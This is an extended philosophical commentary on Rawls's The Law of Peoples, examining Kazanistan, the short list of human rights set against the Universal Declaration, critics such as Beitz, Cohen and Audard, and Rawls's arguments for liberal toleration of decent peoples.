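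Idris raises another doubt, arguing that Rawls's idealised Islam came from an ideologically limited set of texts, conversations and political debates. This matters more for Rawls's remark that Kazanistan is not without precedent in the real world than for his tests of decency. The remark depends on the history being right, while the tests mainly ask whether we can coherently describe such a society and whether we would tolerate it.

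### Unequal religious freedom and the right to leave

Kazanistan's reserved offices are an example of what Rawls calls "liberty of conscience, though not an equal liberty". In a decent society, a state religion may be the ultimate authority on some questions and may control government policy on certain important matters. It may also enjoy privileges that other religions lack. But the society may not persecute any religion or deny its followers the civic and social conditions they need to practise it in peace and without fear.

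Rawls says that a doctrine supporting this inequality isn't reasonable, but he denies that it is *fully unreasonable* (p. 74). A fully reasonable doctrine accepts full and equal liberty of conscience, a fully unreasonable one denies it entirely, and traditional doctrines that allow a measure of it fall in between. For example, a church that wants the state to burn heretics is fully unreasonable, while one that wants the head of state to be a believer but leaves heretics free to hold their services is in the middle category. Rawls accepts such doctrines in decent peoples without saying that they are right, and he regards Kazanistan as less than perfectly just.

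Rawls says that because religious freedom may be unequal, a hierarchical society must allow people to emigrate and help them do so. He wants the right to be more than a formality for religious minorities, although he qualifies the duty in a footnote, saying that a people should provide assistance "when feasible". Suppose a family's sect can worship freely, but the family's children can never hold high office. The right to leave does the family little good if they have passports but no money for the journey.

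People who want to emigrate also need somewhere to go. Rawls anticipates this objection and replies that many rights depend on someone else's cooperation, such as the right to marry or to invite people into one's house. Jenkins infers that other societies have an obligation to accept people who leave because their country treats them unequally. But the comparison with marriage suggests otherwise, since my right to marry does not oblige anyone to marry me. If Rawls means the comparison seriously, other societies may have no obligation to admit emigrants, and the right to emigrate will not protect families whom nobody admits. Members of Kazanistan's minorities have also lived there for generations, and a family that emigrates loses the community whose religious life the country protects.

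### Four cases

The tests are easier to understand when applied to particular societies. Kazanistan is the one that Rawls designed to pass.

| Society | Peaceful? | Secures human rights at home? | Gives members a political role? | Rawls's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanistan | Yes | Yes | Yes, through groups | Decent people |
| A kind monarch who consults nobody | Yes | Yes | No | Benevolent absolutism |
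| A state that consults every group but bans minority worship | Yes | No | Yes, through groups | Outlaw state |
| A democracy that goes to war for oil | No | Yes | Yes, through elections | Outlaw state |

Suppose the kind monarch runs good hospitals, tortures nobody and leaves every religion alone. His judges explain their rulings in open court and sincerely believe that the law serves everyone. He seems to do well on the three-part account of the legal system, which does not mention consultation. Rawls connects the legal system to consultation on page 72, where he argues that an official's sincere belief in the justice of the law must include respect for the possibility of dissent. Still, a judge could listen to objections in court while the king decided all policy alone. It is clearer to treat a political role for members as a separate requirement, which the monarchy fails to meet. A benevolent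 absolutism is therefore not well-ordered and is not an equal member of the Society of Peoples. But it has the right to defend itself against invasion, as does any nonaggressive society that honours human rights (p. 92).

A state that bans minority worship is not decent, even if its consultation is exemplary. Members of the minority may choose their own representatives, object in the assembly and receive careful replies, but the ban still denies them freedom of religion, which is a human right. A generous emigration scheme does not make up for this, because Rawls requires both the freedom to practise and the freedom to leave. The state is therefore an outlaw state, even if it is peaceful abroad (p. 90).

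The democracy in the last row may have free elections, equal rights and a strong welfare system, and so treat its own members much better than Kazanistan does. But Rawls says that if it fights to gain wealth or natural resources, it no longer honours the Law of Peoples and becomes an outlaw state (p. 91). Kazanistan, which excludes Christians from high office, would then be in better international standing than a country that lets them become president. Rawls accepts this because he distinguishes how a people treats other peoples from how it treats its own members. In a milder footnote, he says that when "so-called liberal societies" fight such wars, it only shows that they may act wrongly. It is unclear whether a single war for resources makes a democracy an outlaw or whether the war has to reflect a settled policy.

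### How precise are the tests?

Rawls does not derive these conditions from a definition of decency (p. 67). He says that the criteria "are not deduced, but enumerated and characterized" (p. 87). He offers no list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and he expects people to disagree. Readers have to judge for themselves whether a society that meets the criteria deserves acceptance, and he conjectures that most reasonable citizens of liberal societies will agree that it does. Some conditions are still firm, such as honouring human rights, which he says is necessary for decency (p. 80).

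Rawls's own summaries differ, however. The one on page 67 includes the requirement that law impose moral duties but omits the consultation hierarchy, while the one on page 88 does the reverse. Page 88 also describes the representative bodies as elected, but the guidelines for Kazanistan require only that a body include some of the group's own members. A council whose members the rulers appoint from each minority would therefore meet the guideline but not the description on page 88.

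Rawls also leaves open who defines the groups. A Christian woman who farms might belong with the Christians, the women or the farmers, and these groups may want different things. If the government assigns her to the farmers, it may never hear her views on marriage law. An atheist may have no group unless the government creates one.

Other phrases are clear in extreme cases but vague in many cases between them. Rawls requires a "sufficient measure" of liberty of conscience. Banning minority worship violates this requirement and barring non-Muslims from being judges does not, but the phrase leaves unclear whether a state meets it if it lets a minority pray in its old temples but refuses permission for new ones. If the community grew, its members would gradually lose the ability to worship together, even though prayer was still allowed.

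Some of this imprecision is common to Rawls's whole method. Jenkins points out that in his domestic theory, Rawls also settles what counts as reasonable by stating criteria and asking whether we can endorse them on reflection, without using the original position. A reader who finds the account of decency arbitrary for this reason should say the same about his account of the reasonable citizen. But the judgment has greater consequences in the international case. A citizen whose neighbours find her religion unreasonable keeps her vote and her other rights as long as she obeys the law, whereas liberal peoples refuse equal membership to a society they judge not quite decent.

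## Which human rights must every society honour, and why so few?

Honouring human rights is the firmest of Rawls's conditions for decency, and the duty does not apply only to decent societies. Rawls holds that these rights bind all societies, including outlaw states whose rulers have never recognised them (pp. 80–81). He gives a short list on page 65:

1. Life, which includes security and the means of subsistence.
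2. Liberty, meaning freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought.
3. Personal property.
4. Formal equality, meaning that officials treat similar cases similarly.

Rawls says these are "among" the human rights, so he may not intend the list to be complete. On page 79 he calls human rights a special class of urgent rights and also mentions the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide.

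Rawls agrees with the philosopher Henry Shue that the right to life includes a minimum of economic security, because people need some means to make sensible use of any liberty. A government that withholds stored grain while a province starves therefore violates human rights, even if it uses no violence. Formal equality, however, requires much less than equal rights. A law that reserves judgeships for Muslims can satisfy it, as long as officials turn away every Christian applicant.

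### The 1993 list and the Universal Declaration

In the 1993 lecture, Rawls also counts freedom of association and the right to emigrate as human rights. The book still requires decent peoples to let their members leave, but its list of human rights omits this right, and Rawls drops freedom of association without explanation. He also changes the place of human rights in his argument. In the lecture, he tries to derive them by arguing that a legal system must already respect them if it imposes real duties on everyone and its judges reasonably believe that it serves a common good. In the book, securing them is part of the condition that the legal system has to meet.

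The usual benchmark for such a list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. In a footnote on page 80, Rawls accepts Articles 3 to 18 of its thirty articles as "human rights proper", pending some questions of interpretation that he does not specify. He adds the rights that follow from these, which cover the extreme cases in the conventions on genocide (1948) and apartheid (1973). He regards other parts of the Declaration as liberal aspirations, such as Article 1's statement that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Others, such as the rights to social security (Article 22) and to equal pay for equal work (Article 23), seem to him to presuppose particular institutions. He never mentions Articles 19 to 21, which fall just outside the range he accepts.

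| Right | 1993 lecture | Page 65 of the book | Universal Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Yes | Yes | Article 25 |
| Security of the person | Yes | Yes | Article 3 |
| Freedom from slavery | Yes | Yes | Article 4 |
| Like treatment of like cases | Yes | Yes | Articles 6–11, in more detail |
| Emigration | Yes | No, but decent peoples must allow it (p. 74) | Article 13 |
| Equal rights in marriage | No | No | Article 16 |
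| Personal property | Yes | Yes | Article 17 |
| Some liberty of conscience | Yes | Yes | Article 18, in a stronger form |
| Free expression | No | No | Article 19 |
| Freedom of association | Yes | No | Article 20 |
| Voting in free elections | No | No | Article 21 |

The footnote and the list on page 65 do not match. Subsistence is on the list, but the Declaration covers food, housing and medical care in Article 25, outside the range Rawls accepts. Articles 3 to 18 also include several rights he never lists, such as privacy, a nationality and asylum from persecution.

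Article 16 is the most problematic. It gives adults the right to marry regardless of religion, and gives men and women equal rights during marriage and when it ends. Many traditional legal systems have forbidden women to marry outside their religion, or have made divorce much easier for husbands than for wives. If everything in Article 16 is a human right, these systems violate human rights, and Kazanistan may have done so before it reformed the position of women. Rawls could avoid this result by treating Article 16 as one of his questions of interpretation, but then Articles 3 to 18 would no longer be a reliable guide to what he accepts.

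The apartheid convention is also hard to reconcile with Rawls's account. Laws that keep a racial group out of a country's political life can amount to apartheid under the convention if they serve one race's systematic domination of another. Yet Rawls calls Kazanistan decent even though it keeps non-Muslims out of its highest offices. He may think that exclusion by race is worse because nobody can change their race, or that Kazanistan's consultation with its minorities makes the difference, but he doesn't say.

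If we take the footnote at face value, the list is not so short. Its sixteen articles include most of the protections a defendant needs in a criminal court, from the ban on torture to the presumption of innocence. The rights clearly missing are those people use to take part in politics. Suppose a newspaper editor in Kazanistan prints attacks on the rulers' foreign policy. Human rights, as Rawls understands them, protect her from torture, arbitrary arrest and persecution for what she thinks, but they do not protect the newspaper. She can object through the body that represents her group, and officials must answer her. In the lecture, Rawls says that individuals in such a society lack the right of free speech they would have in a liberal one. He leaves open whether, as some critics claim, only democracies reliably protect even the urgent rights (p. 79).

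### What the rights are for

Rawls gives human rights three roles in the Law of Peoples (p. 80):

1. A society must honour them for its political institutions and its legal order to be decent.
2. If a society honours them, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, which for Rawls includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as war.
3. They set a limit to pluralism among peoples. A society cannot defend slavery as part of its culture and expect others to respect it as one more way of life.

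A decent people must honour human rights, be peaceful and consult its members, but a society need only honour human rights to be protected from force. A kind monarch who consults nobody is not decent, yet other peoples may not impose sanctions to make him hold consultations. Rawls must mean that if a society honours human rights, its treatment of its own members gives others no reason to use force. Taken literally, the protection would also cover a democracy that honours every human right at home and invades its neighbour for oil, but Rawls allows the neighbour to defend itself and its allies to help. When a society does violate human rights, he allows force over those violations only in grave cases.

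The list is short largely because of its link with force. If Rawls added a right to vote in free elections, Kazanistan's constitution would violate human rights, and Kazanistan would lose its guarantee against sanctions. Each right added to the list exposes more societies to coercion. In *Peace or Justice?*, Audard (2006) asks whether we are ready to go to war to protect equal freedom of expression and the full list of human rights everywhere and at any time. If we are not, she suggests, we need a more limited list for such decisions.

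In the lecture, Rawls says that human rights are designed for this role in a law of peoples "for the present age". He has in mind the limits that international law has placed on sovereignty since the Second World War. Philosophers call this a political conception of human rights, because it identifies them by their function in international politics. Cruft, in *Human Rights as Rights*, attributes such conceptions to Beitz, Pogge, Ronald Dworkin and Joshua Cohen as well as Rawls. Others explain what is special about human rights by the values they protect, such as personhood, needs or freedom. Pogge does not accept Rawls's short list, so holding a political conception does not by itself commit anyone to it.

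### Social cooperation instead of human nature

Many people would ground human rights in a view of what human beings are, such as that God created them with equal worth, or that their powers of reason and moral judgment entitle them to certain treatment. Rawls does not deny these views (p. 68), but he leaves them out of the Law of Peoples because decent peoples might reject them as liberal or as peculiar to the West.

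Rawls offers two accounts of the same rights. In a liberal society, human rights are some of the many rights that citizens have. A decent hierarchical society treats people first as members of groups, and their human rights enable them to carry out their duties and cooperate with others. For example, a farmer cannot do his duty to his village if someone can sell him or let him starve. Rawls concludes that human rights are necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation. When a regime regularly violates them, he says, there is only command by force.

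This argument works well for slavery but less well for liberty of conscience. A state that bans a minority's worship may still have markets, courts and taxes in which the minority takes part, and it would be strange to call that a slave system. Rawls needs a stronger idea of cooperation, in which members can see the law as a source of duties and not only of threats. A believer who is forbidden to pray may well obey that law only out of fear, so the stronger idea supports liberty of conscience. But it may also support rights that Rawls leaves out, since a woman who has no say in the marriage laws might also obey them only out of fear. Rawls would answer that a decent society must consult her group, but he makes consultation a condition of decency and not a human right, so the idea of cooperation does not explain why his list stops where it does.

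The argument also has trouble with people who do not cooperate. In the lecture, Rawls says he designed his ideas of justice for people who can take a full part in society throughout their lives, and he treats what we owe to those who cannot as a further problem. Someone with a severe mental disability may never carry out duties in any group. An account based on the worth of human beings gives her a right to life directly. Rawls can reply that the law must secure human rights for "all members of the people", and that she is a member whether or not she contributes. But this reply may not cover a refugee who crossed the border last week, who may be neither a contributor nor a member.

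Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's *Collected Papers*, defends the appeal to cooperation in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice* (2006). He argues that the Law of Peoples provides principles for the foreign policy of liberal peoples, and that if a decent people keeps to that law, honours human rights and pursues a common good, liberal peoples should not impose liberties on it that it "cannot endorse". This is a good account of what outsiders may do, but a less convincing account of what individuals can claim, because a people's failure to endorse a liberty may only mean that its rulers and its majority reject it. For example, a Christian in Kazanistan who wants to run for its highest office can endorse the liberty to do so.

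Katzer (2022) argues in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* that the value of self-determination best explains the list. This would account for the omissions better than cooperation does, since a self-governing people might reasonably expect to decide how to choose its rulers. It would still have to explain why religious freedom is not also left to each people.

### Do the rights depend on what justifies intervention?

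Beitz and the American philosopher James Nickel object that Rawls confuses the question of which rights people have with the question of which violations would justify intervention. If a government closes every opposition newspaper, other countries might have good reasons not to impose sanctions, which could hurt the population and strengthen the government. The editors could still have a human right to publish.

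Beitz bases his account on how governments, international bodies and campaigners have used human rights since the Second World War. In a 2001 article, *Human Rights as a Common Concern*, he describes them as a standard for criticising a country's institutions, a goal for reforming them and, increasingly, a way to judge international institutions. His book *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009) develops this into a two-level model. States have the main responsibility for protecting certain urgent interests of the people who live in them. When a state fails to do so, outsiders have a reason to act, but this may mean publishing a report, helping to train judges or supporting local campaigners. Force is an extreme case. In his 2006 essay *Are Human Rights Mainly Implemented by Intervention?*, Nickel argues that they are not. If most work for human rights relies on persuasion and assistance, the list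 of rights can be much longer without exposing any country to invasion.

The charge of confusion is too strong. Rawls distinguishes human rights from constitutional rights and from the rights of democratic citizenship (p. 79), and he presents them as a special class with a special role. He can say that he uses the term for one purpose and that Beitz and Nickel use it for another. But if the difference is only terminological, he has no grounds for saying that Articles 3 to 18 contain the human rights "proper" and that other articles state liberal aspirations, a claim that sounds like a correction of everyone else's usage.

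The disagreement matters in practice if it affects what outsiders may do short of force. Suppose a United Nations committee publishes a report criticising censorship in Kazanistan. Rawls counts diplomatic sanctions as a kind of forceful intervention, but a critical report is hardly a sanction. In the lecture, he says that critical commentary in liberal societies is consistent with the liberties and integrity of nonliberal ones. This seems to permit criticism by newspapers and citizens, but he is less clear about official bodies. If he would accept the committee's report, he could also accept a longer list of rights for such reports, and little would separate him from Nickel. Otherwise he would shield decent peoples from scrutiny that is now routine.

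Unlike a standard for criticism, a threshold for coercion needs to be precise, because a government that might face sanctions should be able to find out in advance what would trigger them. Simpson (2021), in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, argues more generally that our wish for a theory that gives determinate answers can support a minimal view of human rights. Rawls's list is precise enough about slavery but not about liberty of conscience, where the phrase "sufficient measure" leaves too much open.

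### Few assumptions or few rights?

In *Minimalism About Human Rights*, the American political philosopher Joshua Cohen begins with the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff, who gives priority to stopping torture, beatings, killings, rape and assault. This is narrower than Rawls's list, which includes subsistence. Cohen distinguishes two ways in which a view of human rights can be minimal. It can be minimal in its justification, not tying the rights to any one religion or philosophy so that people can support them for different reasons, or minimal in its content, including few rights.

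Respect for other traditions supports the first kind of minimalism, but Cohen denies that it supports the second. Suppose a Muslim defends a universal right to education because the Qur'an praises knowledge, while a follower of Kant defends it as a condition of autonomy. They accept the same right for different reasons. If we assume that different traditions can agree only on a ban on cruelty, we underestimate what their members might come to accept.

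Cohen's distinction weakens one defence of Rawls. Leaving theories of human nature out of the Law of Peoples keeps its justification minimal, but it does not explain why free expression is missing from Rawls's list of human rights. A decent people might support free expression for religious reasons of its own. The explanation must therefore rest mostly on the link between human rights and coercion.

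In *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006), Cohen accepts that justice requires democracy but denies that this alone makes it a human right, since few people think that every right required by justice is a human right. He illustrates this with Rawls's own theory of domestic justice. Under the difference principle, a low-paid worker in a rich democracy may be entitled to a larger share of its wealth, but it would be odd to say that her country violates her human rights if her share is slightly too small. In Cohen's view, human rights require a political process that represents people's different interests, allows them to dissent and makes the government explain its decisions. This is close to Rawls's consultation hierarchy, but Cohen makes it a human right. A kind monarch who consults nobody therefore violates human rights on Cohen's account but not on Rawls's.

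Lever (2017) is still uncomfortable with the claim that justice requires democracy while human rights require something less. She attributes her discomfort more to large gaps in our understanding of rights than to the possibility that democracy is not a human right.

Rawls could use Cohen's distinction to answer Nickel by saying that the people of Kazanistan have a right to vote as a matter of justice, but not a human right that other peoples may enforce. But he would then have to accept that Kazanistan wrongs its members by denying them the vote. He regards Kazanistan as less than perfectly just, but he does not judge its institutions by the liberal argument for domestic justice.

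### Are the rights a liberal export?

Rawls also faces the opposite charge, that even this list imposes Western values on everyone else. In the version Audard sets out and then assesses, Rawls begins with a liberal conception of justice, extends it to the world and gives it universal scope without consulting the people concerned. His hope that decent peoples will become more liberal can remind critics of the colonial "norm of civilisation", which treated societies outside the liberal West as uncivilised. Chris Naticchia (1998) argues in *Human Rights, Liberalism, and Rawls's Law of Peoples* that the justification of the rights relies on a substantive precondition for taking part in the agreement. Rawls admits only societies that already honour human rights, so their agreement to honour them is no evidence that the rights have wide appeal.

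Rawls claims that human rights are not "politically parochial" (p. 65), meaning that a society can honour them without becoming liberal. He can't mean that every culture accepts them, since he uses them to set a limit to pluralism. He selects the societies in advance, but this doesn't matter here because he only needs to show that a nonliberal society could honour these rights. He also argues that whether a law is ethnocentric depends on its content, not on whether liberals drew it up. In his view, the Law of Peoples requires of other societies only what they can reasonably grant without accepting a position of inferiority (p. 121).

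Most of the list passes this test. A society can abolish slavery, feed the hungry and apply its laws consistently without adopting elections or giving up its official religion. Audard cites the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who shows that many tolerant societies have rested on nonliberal beliefs. She uses this to criticise Rawls's tendency to treat toleration as a discovery of liberal constitutionalism, but it supports his claim that nonliberal societies can honour a right to some religious freedom. She also observes that human rights had almost no impact in Germany and Italy until after 1945, because those countries had struggled for national independence rather than constitutional rights. If so, a Western past does not guarantee respect for human rights.

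Audard thinks Rawls's emphasis on reciprocity and self-determination does much to answer the charge of imperialism, though not entirely to her satisfaction. She thinks he must then face the cosmopolitan complaint about women and minorities who have no power inside "decent" peoples.

The hardest case is the freedom to change one's religion, which Article 18 includes. Saudi Arabia abstained from the General Assembly's 1948 vote on the Declaration, partly because of this freedom. Pakistan voted in favour, and its delegate cited the Qur'an to defend the freedom, so some Muslims could accept it without becoming liberals. The rulers of Kazanistan could presumably accept it too, since they believe that only God may punish wrong belief.

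Rawls's second account of human rights, on which people have the rights they need to carry out their duties as members of groups, gives a society little reason to accept the freedom to leave one's religion. A Muslim needs freedom of worship to carry out his duties as a Muslim, but not the freedom to leave Islam. The account therefore offers little basis for criticizing a society that lets every religious community worship in peace but punishes anyone who leaves his own, even though that society violates Article 18. To condemn it, Rawls has to rely on the idea that individuals may question the religion into which they were born, which is much closer to liberalism than the rest of his list.

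## Why should liberal peoples tolerate decent ones instead of pressing them to change?

Rawls thinks liberal peoples should accept as equals some societies that, by liberal principles, wrong their own members. He says that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by those principles, and he accepts that permitting the injustice takes strong reasons (p. 62). Readers can easily miss this concession and take him to mean that Kazanistan is just in its own way, a claim that would be easier to defend.

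Rawls agrees that governments that propose sanctions may be ignorant or arrogant, a common reason for restraint, but he denies that the case for toleration rests only on this danger (p. 83). Suppose a liberal government were certain that a six-month embargo would open every office in Kazanistan to Christians, with no bloodshed or lasting hardship. If the risk of error were the only objection, the government should impose the embargo. On Rawls's view it still should not, because a decent society's institutions deserve respect.

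### More than leaving a society alone

Rawls's toleration includes recognition, so Kazanistan has a place in the Society of Peoples, which the kind monarch does not. It belongs to the Confederation of Peoples, helps settle fair rules of trade and may borrow from the cooperative bank. It also has a duty, which Rawls calls a duty of civility (p. 59), to explain its conduct towards other peoples in terms they can share. If Kazanistan closes a strait to foreign ships, it has to cite self-defence or a treaty rather than a verse of the Qur'an. Liberal governments owe Kazanistan the same kind of explanation.

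*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, a defence of Rawls, points out that if toleration were only restraint, liberals could tolerate a society they called oppressive by leaving it alone for some unrelated reason, such as the cost of a war. Since Rawls's toleration includes respect, he has to show that decent societies deserve it.

### From "not liberal" to "subject to sanctions"

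The policy of pressing every society to become liberal moves from the premise that nonliberal societies treat their members unequally to the conclusion that they are *therefore* always fit targets for sanctions. Rawls puts the "therefore" in italics (p. 60) because he accepts the premise and objects to the inference. His reply goes like this:

1. By liberal standards, every nonliberal society treats some of its members unjustly.
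2. The injustice of a society does not by itself settle what outsiders may do about it.
3. To settle that, we need principles for relations between peoples, and we have yet to work them out.
4. So we cannot assume at the outset that nonliberal societies are always fit targets for sanctions.

Liberals already accept the second premise when they deal with one another. Rawls notes that some liberal societies are far more egalitarian than others and that liberal peoples tolerate these differences (p. 84). A Swede who thinks American health insurance is unjust does not conclude that Sweden should tax American goods until Congress improves it. A critic can answer that barring Christians from high office is a worse injustice than poor health insurance. But the critic then has to say which injustices justify sanctions and why, and Rawls complains that his opponents skip this step.

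Calling decent societies oppressive does not settle whether liberal peoples should tolerate them. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* argues that we can call a use of state power oppressive only by some standard of how states should use their power. If that standard is the liberal list of constitutional freedoms, every decent society is oppressive by definition, and the word cannot help us decide. If the standard is Rawls's list of human rights, Kazanistan meets it and so is not oppressive.

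Beitz makes a similar charge against Rawls. According to Jenkins, Beitz thinks Rawls puts peoples in the original position because of a generous, pretheoretical feeling that liberal states should tolerate nonliberal cultures, so the original position can give that feeling no further support. Jenkins replies that an original position of free and equal persons is no more neutral, because it will produce principles that nonliberal societies cannot accept. She compares it to a procedure based on one interpretation of the Koran, which could justify coercing liberal democracies. The comparison shows that neither procedure can serve as an independent test of toleration, though not that the two are equally good. Rawls still needs positive reasons for toleration, and his complaint about the "therefore" does not supply any.

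### Respect

Rawls gives his main positive reason on pages 61 and 62:

1. If liberal peoples use sanctions to make every society liberal, they deny decent peoples a due measure of respect.
2. This may wound the self-respect of those peoples and of their members, and cause great bitterness and resentment.
3. Denying respect to a people requires strong reasons.
4. The obvious reasons are missing, since decent peoples protect human rights, consult their members and answer dissent.
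5. So liberal peoples should not use sanctions to make decent peoples liberal.

Resentment alone cannot justify this conclusion. The slaveholders of the American South resented the abolitionists, but that did not mean anyone owed slavery respect. Rawls says in his discussion of rich and poor countries that feelings of inferiority count only if they are justified (p. 114). By the same rule, a decent people's resentment counts only if liberals owe it respect. So the argument depends on the word "due" in the first premise, and the features of decent societies in the fourth premise have to show that the respect is due.

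Whether liberal peoples should tolerate decent ones depends on how much weight we give to the equality that decent societies lack. A Christian lawyer in Kazanistan might say that liberal peoples have a strong reason to put pressure on her government because it will never let her become a judge. Foreign pressure might not wound her self-respect at all, and she might find it more painful to watch liberal governments welcome her rulers as equals. Rawls writes as if the members of a people share in its pride, and he imagines Kazanistan's minorities as loyal, but those with the least power have the least reason to feel this way.

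Rawls argues that mutual respect among peoples is valuable in itself, and that contempt on one side and bitterness on the other can only damage it. He returns to this near the end of the book (p. 122), where he says that liberals who might think the world would be better if every society had to be liberal overlook the importance of mutual respect.

*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* describes the problem as a conflict between two liberal commitments. Liberals want to justify their terms to everyone willing to keep them, but they also want every society to treat its members as equals. The paper does not try to settle the conflict. Rawls settles it in favour of respect, but says little about why damage to relations between peoples should outweigh the exclusion of Kazanistan's Christians.

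### Reform

Rawls also has an argument for liberals who do not think they owe Kazanistan any respect:

1. All societies change gradually, and dissent can change a decent people's common good idea of justice.
2. Recognition encourages this change, while withholding respect might well stifle it.
3. Liberal democracy is in fact the better form of society, so a decent people that receives due respect may come to see its advantages.
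4. So liberals who hope for a more liberal world should recognise decent peoples and let them reform in their own way.

Rawls adds that liberal peoples should have confidence in their convictions (p. 62). If equal citizenship is as attractive as they believe, other societies can learn its value by watching it work.

This argument depends on how governments respond to recognition and to pressure, and Rawls cites no cases when he makes it. Recognition could also have the opposite effect, since rulers who are sure of their standing abroad may feel less need to listen to critics at home, and the critics lose a possible ally. Rawls says only that a respected society "may be more likely" to become liberal, and testing this would require evidence from actual nonliberal states.

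Jenkins thinks a theory of political change underlies all of *The Law of Peoples*. In an earlier book, *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that a society can stay united around one comprehensive doctrine only if the state uses its power to maintain that unity. Jenkins takes this to suggest that a decent society will eventually break down or become oppressive unless dissent helps it adapt. On her reading, other peoples may interfere once a decent society starts to fail, but they may not hasten its failure.

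Hoping for reform is also in some tension with showing respect. If Kazanistan's rulers learned that liberal governments had welcomed them as the surest way to liberalise their country, they might feel patronised. Rawls says the Law of Peoples allows decent peoples "to find their own way to honor those ideals" (p. 122). The ideals are those of liberal democracy, so he seems to assume that decent peoples are already heading towards them. He can avoid the insult only if liberals hope for reform but recognise Kazanistan whether or not it reforms.

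### Self-determination

The last argument starts from what a culture does for the people who live in it:

1. It is good for individuals and associations to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public and civic life.
2. People do much of this through their own political society.
3. Coercion by outsiders takes decisions about that life away from the people who live it.
4. So the Law of Peoples should leave significant room for self-determination, and liberal peoples should not coerce decent ones.

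Rawls believes that some cultures are good in themselves, but he sets that question aside (p. 61), so the argument needs only the benefit to individuals and associations. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* treats the right of self-determination in the same way. A group can hold a right collectively because of what the right does for its members, even if the group is not a person with interests of its own. This answers the suspicion that Rawls values peoples above persons. The paper also explains why his domestic theory does not mention citizens' interest in self-determination. That theory assumes a closed society, so citizens can take their self-determination for granted.

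Liberal peoples have reason to want self-determination for themselves too. Kreide expected liberal representatives to write their domestic principles into international law. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* argues that liberal peoples would gain little from this, because their own constitutions already secure the rights those principles protect, and would lose some control over their own affairs. If they made the difference principle part of international law, and one country's voters later preferred another liberal principle for distributing income, that country could not adopt it without breaking the agreement. Or a country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks might want to restrict speech that supports the terrorists. The paper argues that the country's own public should decide this, not the Society of Peoples. If so, Rawls did not make room for self-determination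 in order to accommodate decent peoples.

The argument nevertheless works better for democracies than for Kazanistan, because democratic citizens choose the people who make the decisions. The Christian lawyer takes part in civic life and has representatives who speak for her, but when foreigners let Kazanistan decide its own future, the decision falls to people she cannot remove. Jenkins acknowledges that someone could argue on these grounds that genuine self-determination requires liberal citizenship.

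### How far the arguments reach

The four arguments depend on different premises, and some also apply to societies that Rawls does not want to admit. The table tests them on the kind monarch, a benevolent absolutism.

| Argument | Does it hold if decent societies never reform? | Does it depend on facts? | Does it also favour the kind monarch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| We cannot infer sanctions from injustice alone | Yes | No | Yes, until we have principles for his case |
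| Sanctions deny due respect | Yes | Partly, on whether they cause resentment | Only if his government deserves respect |
| Recognition encourages reform | No | Yes | Yes, if recognition would encourage him too |
| Self-determination is good for people | Yes | Partly, on whether people value their public life | To some extent, since his subjects are attached to their culture but have no say |

It is unclear how much Rawls relies on the prospect of reform. He calls mutual respect the most important reason for toleration. But when he says what overrides the lack of liberal justice in decent societies, he mentions a political climate that encourages "reforms in a liberal direction" (p. 62). If the reforms never came, respect and self-determination would have to justify permanently excluding some people from equal citizenship. Many liberals could accept that Kazanistan's Christians must wait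 a generation for equal citizenship, but fewer would accept that their descendants will never have it.

The monarch is a problem because Rawls wants to admit Kazanistan but exclude him. Foreign recognition might encourage him to reform, and his subjects may love their country. He might even follow the Law of Peoples out of conviction, which *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* regards as the more important of its two grounds for respecting decent peoples. But he does not consult his subjects, and Rawls can reasonably say that a people's political life deserves less respect when its members have no part in it. Yet if having a say matters enough to exclude the monarch, it is hard to see why having an unequal say should make no difference to Kazanistan's standing.

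### What a liberal government may and may not do

Rawls advises against some rewards as well as military, economic and diplomatic sanctions. He thinks that a liberal government should not pay other peoples to become more liberal, and that the United Nations, in its ideal form, should not offer its members incentives to do so (pp. 84–85). Incentives from the United Nations would cause serious conflict among its members, since some would be using a common institution to promote their own form of government.

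Liberal peoples may still criticize decent ones, as in the 1993 lecture, and Rawls adds that they may base their objections on political liberalism or on a religious or philosophical doctrine (p. 84). A bishop may preach that Kazanistan's constitution offends God, but his government may not act for that reason. The case for intervention has to rest on reasons that belong to the Law of Peoples, and Rawls thinks a stable peace depends on following this rule.

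Private citizens may also raise money to help another society liberalise, so a foundation could offer to pay for a women's legal clinic in Kazanistan. A decent people may itself ask a body like the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a loan to reform its institutions, and the lender should treat the request like any other. Rawls fears that giving reform loans special priority could also cause conflict between liberal and decent peoples. He says in a footnote that, in practice, the IMF often attaches political conditions to its loans, including some that seem to require more liberal and democratic institutions.

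The ban on incentives is harder to defend than the ban on sanctions, since a people can always refuse a subsidy. Rawls only suggests the ban on incentives. He says that self-determination is an important good, that liberal foreign policy should not even appear coercive, and that a liberal government should give more thought to its duty to assist burdened societies. Jenkins has reservations about forbidding every measure that might push a decent people towards liberalism in "one clean sweep". Tied aid and a diplomatic rebuke, for instance, may need separate treatment.

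The argument from respect gives some support to Rawls's ban on government subsidies for liberal reform in decent societies. If I offer a friend money to change his religion, he has good reason to be offended, even though he can say no. A government that subsidized another people's liberal reforms would similarly show that its own people officially regards the other's constitution as something to buy out. A private foundation does not speak for a whole people, which may be why Rawls allows it to offer such subsidies. A rich foundation could still have more influence on a small country than many governments do.

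### Two clauses in a trade agreement

Suppose a liberal democracy and Kazanistan agree to cut tariffs on each other's goods. The democracy proposes a clause that lets either side suspend the cuts if the other commits grave violations of human rights, such as slavery or the persecution of a religion. Suspension would be an economic sanction, which Rawls allows in grave cases of this kind (p. 36). Kazanistan already honours these rights, so it would not have to change anything, and it could use the clause against the democracy. Rawls even accepts a similar condition on aid to burdened societies. Well-ordered peoples may insist that women make up a majority of any group that represents women's fundamental interests, because this protects human rights and so does not improperly undermine the recipient's religion or culture (pp. 110–111).

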